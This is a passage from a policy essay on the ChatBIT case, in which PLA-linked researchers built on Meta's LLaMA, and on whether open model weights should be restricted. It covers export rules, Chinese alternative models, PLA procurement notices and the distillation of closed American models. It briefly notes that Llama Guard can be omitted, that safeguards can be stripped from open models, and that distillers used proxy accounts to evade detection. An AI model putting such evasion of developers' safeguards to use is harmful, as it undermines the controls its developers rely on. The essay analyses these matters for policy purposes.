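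Meyer found the same logic in the rules for encryption software, where open-source code is exempt from some American restrictions if its makers publish it "without restrictions on its further dissemination". The first LLaMA did not clearly qualify for this exemption, because Meta vetted applicants and forbade them to share the model. But in 2023 the Commerce Department's list of controlled technologies had no entry for AI model weights anyway.

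The Commerce Department added export controls on model weights in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule, mainly governed exports of advanced chips, but it also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted all published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control.

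LLaMA-13B would have been far below the threshold even without the exemption. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion weights and a trillion training tokens, took about 7.8 × 10²² operations, or about 1/1,300 of the threshold. Even the largest Llama of 2024, with 405 billion weights, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, under half the threshold.

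The rule came ten weeks after the Reuters story, but it extended a series of chip controls that began in October 2022, and its treatment of open weights was the opposite of what ChatBIT's critics wanted. It never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

In the week of the Reuters story, the Treasury finished the rules the story mentioned, which limit American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. The rules carried out an executive order that President Biden had signed in August 2023, so ChatBIT cannot have prompted them. They would not have stopped the project either, since it used Meta's free Llama model and, as far as anyone knows, no American investment.

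### From open models to distillation

Since then, federal policy has moved towards open models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to encourage open-source and open-weight AI, arguing that such models could become global standards and so had strategic value. It left developers to decide whether to release their models openly. The plan did not cite ChatBIT, and its case for open models closely resembles the one Clegg had made in November 2024. Kaplan endorsed the plan on Meta's behalf.

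In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of using a different route to American AI, distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, Kratsios wrote that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. He promised to share information about such attempts with American companies and help them coordinate their defences, and said the administration was exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

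ASIS does not mention ChatBIT or Llama in its account of the memo. Distilling a closed model requires repeatedly querying it through accounts that the developer can close. Closing such accounts would not have affected the ChatBIT team, which had Llama's weights.

Zuckerberg disagrees with the administration about distillation. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that he defended it in an August 2026 essay as part of a principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". But Meta's 2023 Llama 2 licence forbade people to use the model's output to improve any other large language model, except Llama 2 and its derivatives.

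## Does the case support restricting the release of model weights?

ChatBIT is a poor argument for restricting the release of model weights. It shows that a licence does not stop a foreign army's researchers from using a published model, but these researchers could have done much the same work with a Chinese model. The argument for restriction is better when applied to models far stronger than LLaMA-13B.

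### The argument for restriction

Cheung's remark that licence terms are "paper tigers" was part of a wider complaint about a "trust-based approach" to releasing technology. A developer that publishes weights trusts users to follow the licence, and a rival army has no reason to do so. Cheung wanted "balanced oversight" rather than a ban, but did not explain what an overseer could do about weights that people have already downloaded.

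Acen (2025), in *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, the commentary from Singapore's RSIS, wants governments to use international meetings on military AI to agree on shared rules, set up early warning of suspicious military uses and encourage states to disclose their own projects. She concedes that binding agreements would be hard to enforce, so she also wants developers to build in safeguards.

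Neither of her examples of safeguards would have stopped ChatBIT. One is Llama Guard, a separate Meta model that checks text for harmful content. Anyone running Llama on their own machine can leave it out. The other is BLOOM, an open model that the international BigScience project released with restrictions on its use, but Recorded Future found it among the models named in an AMS patent application.

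The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made the most persuasive case for restriction four days after the Reuters story. *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) conceded that LLaMA-13B was "not particularly powerful" and that a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V2.5, already rivalled a much larger Llama model on most tests. But it warned about Meta's plan to keep publishing better models indefinitely. If an American company published a model well ahead of any in China, it argued, the Chinese military would catch up immediately, without the chips or years of work needed to develop one itself.

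### The argument for openness

Clegg's argument that American open models should set the world's standard depends on a cycle in which developers build on a good free model, write tools for it and publish improved versions, which attract more developers. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a study from the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, describes Chinese companies benefiting from this cycle. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen had the largest family of derived models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. On this view, American limits on open weights would give Chinese companies more users and still leave the PLA with plenty of models.

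Openness also has benefits unrelated to China. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and a small laboratory can study a model it could not afford to train. But setting the standard doesn't keep a model away from the PLA, so supporters of openness have to accept some military use along with these benefits.

William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), doubted that there was much left to protect. He told Reuters that he didn't see how the United States could keep China out of the "cookie jar", because the two countries' best AI scientists work together too much. That is a good reason to doubt that ideas will stay in one country, but it is less convincing about weights, because no scientist could memorize a model's 13 billion parameters.

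### Marginal risk

Three months before the Reuters story, the US Commerce Department published a way to weigh these arguments. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, drew on 332 public comments. It assesses an open release by its marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds to what already exists from closed models and other technologies. For example, a chatbot that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if every library has a book on lock-picking.

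Without that comparison, a government could restrict open models more harshly than other systems that are just as dangerous. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks, including how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones, and to keep the option of imposing restrictions.

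The agency was mainly concerned with models that could help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks or escape human control. LLaMA-13B, which Meta had released 17 months earlier, was at the bottom of the size range the agency considered and was far from posing those dangers.

NTIA also admitted a weakness in its plan. Evidence that justified a restriction might appear only after someone had developed or released the dangerous model, and nobody can take back weights once they are published.

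For a foreign army, a useful measure of a release's marginal risk is how much sooner the army gains an ability. A release that gives it an ability in March instead of July saves it four months.

### ChatBIT without Llama

ChatBIT's makers compared it with Vicuna, which came out on 30 March 2023, so they ran their tests between then and the paper's publication in June 2024. During 2023, Chinese developers released the weights of several models about the size of LLaMA-13B.

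| Model | Developer | Weights | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu | 6 billion | March 2023 |
| Baichuan-13B | Baichuan | 13 billion | July 2023 |
| XVERSE-13B | XVERSE | 13 billion | August 2023 |
| Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan | 13 billion | September 2023 |
| Qwen-14B | Alibaba | 14 billion | September 2023 |
| InternLM-20B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 20 billion | September 2023 |
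| Skywork-13B | Kunlun | 13 billion | October 2023 |

Nobody outside the project knows when the team chose its base model. If it chose in October 2023 or later, it could have picked a Chinese model and lost almost nothing. The only Chinese model in the table that was available in the spring of 2023 was ChatGLM-6B, which is half the size of LLaMA-13B. Baichuan-13B came out about four months after the LLaMA leak, so waiting for it might have delayed the ChatBIT paper from June to October 2024.

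Without Llama, the team would have lost some convenience. Llama had the most guides and ready-made code in 2023, and its mostly English training suited a tool for studying the American armed forces. But a Chinese base model might have been better for a chatbot that answers Chinese analysts. Cheung reported that Chinese researchers complained about how little Chinese text Llama was trained on, and the first LLaMA splits some Chinese characters into three tokens, so a Chinese document fills its short context window sooner.

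One objection is that the Chinese alternatives also drew on Meta's work. Baichuan stated that its first model, released in June 2023, used the same design as LLaMA. But Meta had described that design in a public research paper, which a rule against publishing weights would not have covered.

The marginal risk of LLaMA-13B in this case was therefore a few months at most, for a chatbot whose test results were modest anyway.

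### Which models PLA researchers use now

Later evidence supports this conclusion. In December 2024, the AMS centre where ChatBIT co-author Geng Guotong worked applied to patent a system that turns English websites into short Chinese news briefs. The first inventor listed has the same name as Geng. According to Recorded Future, the application refers to Llama and BLOOM, but also to ChatGLM, Qwen and a Baichuan model. So within six months of the ChatBIT paper, a ChatBIT author seems to have regarded Llama as one of several suitable models.

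NORINCO, the arms maker whose researchers had explored Llama 2 for simulated troops, also had a Chinese alternative. In October 2024 one of its institutes applied for a patent on a military intelligence model made by fine-tuning a version of ChatGLM. The inventors proposed training it on information from spies, intercepted signals, satellite images and public sources. The plan was far more ambitious than ChatBIT and didn't depend on an American model.

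Patent applications are weak evidence of use, though. A September 2024 application from another AMS institute mentions Google DeepMind's Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, which DeepMind never released to the public. The application's inventors were probably listing models they had read about.

The shift to Chinese models extends well beyond the military. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models, then used trained classifiers to separate models the authors had used from those they only mentioned. That left about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin focused on papers that used a single model family, because a paper comparing many models is weaker evidence of which one its authors preferred.

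In the first half of 2026, 44.0 percent of those single-family papers used an open-weight model, and Chinese models made up 60.5 percent of that open-weight use. Chinese open models therefore appeared in about 27 percent of all single-family papers. Llama's share fell from 12.0 percent in 2025 to 8.6 percent. These figures cover science worldwide and don't measure what the PLA uses.

Dunivin's estimates for Chinese institutions are more relevant to the ChatBIT case. After adjusting for differences between fields, he estimated that 2.2 percent of their single-family papers used a Chinese open model in 2023 and 37.1 percent did in 2026. So it was normal for the ChatBIT team to choose an American model at the time, and it would be normal to choose a Chinese one now. The estimates are rough, partly because Dunivin could identify an author's country for only about 40 percent of the 2026 papers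 that used Qwen.

Military purchasing notices provide evidence independent of researchers' accounts of their own work. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 on command, intelligence and targeting. Two of these CSET analysts, McFaul and Bresnick, later found PLA units asking for language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek (*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*). In August 2025, for example, one unit sought a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyze flight paths.

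In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. It mostly covers their use by American companies, but also discusses PLA purchasing. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) lists the following notices.

| Date | What the PLA asked for |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network |
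| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system that could work with both Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network with no internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check medical records |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek in a training range for cyber operations, to support "intelligent attack" |

Open weights suit the May requirement for a network without internet access. The notices record only what the PLA wanted to buy, and the committees identified no live operation in which it had used DeepSeek. (McFaul and Bresnick quote the same phrase, "intelligent attack", from a March 2025 notice for a cyber range in Anhui province, so the two notices may concern one project.)

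Llama has not quite disappeared from these records. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 advanced Nvidia chips for modelling work with Qwen-32B and "DeepSeek-70B". The second name probably refers to DeepSeek's version of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, which DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. If so, the laboratory still wanted to work with a model derived from Llama. That weakens the claim that American releases no longer matter, though the laboratory also listed a Qwen model.

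### Training on the outputs of closed models

A second Reuters investigation, published in July 2026, complicates the argument for closed models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports on a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Cheung had analysed over 60 of them for the Jamestown Foundation, and Reuters added about two dozen military-linked cases.

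The review concerned distillation, the practice Kratsios had complained about in April. A researcher sends many questions or documents to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves its answers. The researcher then fine-tunes a smaller model, the student, to produce similar answers. The researcher does not need the teacher's weights for either step.

The clearest military case comes from PLA Unit 96941. Its researchers wanted help with military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. According to the fuller Reuters text that MyJoyOnline carried, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could do the job inside military networks. Their paper reported no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision, as Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research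 Details Distillation for Military Use*, noted. (Reuters described the unit as one for intelligence and cyber warfare, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force. Outsiders evidently know little about it.)

In the second case, researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training examples for a program that classifies text. They proposed using the program to monitor and moderate social media, which is a less military use than the headline suggests. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer Claude commercially in China.

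These cases show that keeping a model's weights secret does not stop others from using its abilities. Researchers with military ties used GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, both closed models, to train their own. Closed models are also common in ordinary Chinese research. Dunivin estimates that among 2026 papers from Chinese institutions that used a single model family, about 48 percent used a closed model, though not necessarily an American one.

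The figure of 80 can be misleading because it counts papers and patents on distillation in general. One describes researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone. Another describes AMS researchers putting a target-recognition model on field equipment. Reuters did not report that either project used an American language model. Cheung himself wrote that most of the public-security research seemed to distil Chinese models, and called the role of Western models in Chinese AI "not decisive".

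The Reuters review also does not show that closing weights is useless. Unit 96941 obtained a model that summarises code, which is only one of GPT-3.5's skills. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets everything it can do, including abilities that its developer never noticed. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale and can only be one part of a larger training process. She called the models themselves the companies' "crown jewels", because a thief who gets the weights can avoid months of work and millions of dollars in costs.

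Collecting a closed model's answers also takes more effort than downloading released weights. Toner described Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, that would be 16 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the text Meta used to train LLaMA-13B. That is enough to improve a model that already works, but far too little to replace the original training. The developer can also close the accounts used to collect the answers.

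Open-weight models are useful for distillation because they are the easiest starting point for the student model. Strict limits on American open models would not remove that starting point, since Chinese ones are now available.

### What published papers miss

All of this evidence is old or incomplete. Cheung estimates that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish a paper, so the distillation papers describe experiments with the American models of 2023 and 2024. He concludes that the papers show the "floor" of current Chinese abilities. Published work probably also understates those abilities because an army is unlikely to publish its best intelligence tools.

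But the papers may also overstate results, as with ChatBIT. For instance, the claim that the distilled model matched GPT-3.5 comes from the model's own developers. The papers reliably show the minimum that PLA researchers have tried, but they are not reliable evidence of what works.

A purchasing notice doesn't show whether the supplier delivered or whether anyone used the result, and the most sensitive purchases may never appear in public. McFaul and Bresnick caution that the public documents they studied do not support comprehensive claims about the PLA's adoption of AI.

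### When a restriction would matter

The marginal risk of releasing an American model depends on how far it is ahead of the other open models available at the time. A model no better than the latest Qwen or DeepSeek gives the PLA little that it couldn't already get. A model that was a year ahead could give the PLA better capabilities most of a year sooner, so the Foundation for American Innovation was right to separate future releases from ChatBIT. The foundation's forecast that the gap between American and Chinese models would widen has been less accurate, at least in cyber operations.

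The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner cite an American developer's finding from September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier, so by that measure, withholding it kept its abilities out of general circulation for about that long. Even a delay that short can be valuable if defenders use it to fix their software. LLaMA-13B had a similar lead over Baichuan-13B, but delaying a military reference chatbot by a few months would not protect anyone.

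The committees' proposals show how far the debate has moved since Moolenaar's statement on ChatBIT. He is one of the two chairmen behind the 2026 report, whose first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report makes 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Other recommendations would require better records of which models a product contains and systematic testing of Chinese models. The chairmen also want to penalize companies that extract abilities from American models without permission.

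The committees warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. The same would probably be true of an equally strong American open-weight model, which the PLA could also download. An American open-weight programme makes sense if its models stay close in capability to those China already publishes, because they would then compete for users without giving the PLA much. Before releasing much stronger models, its managers would have to test what each one adds to an attacker's abilities and be willing to hold one back.
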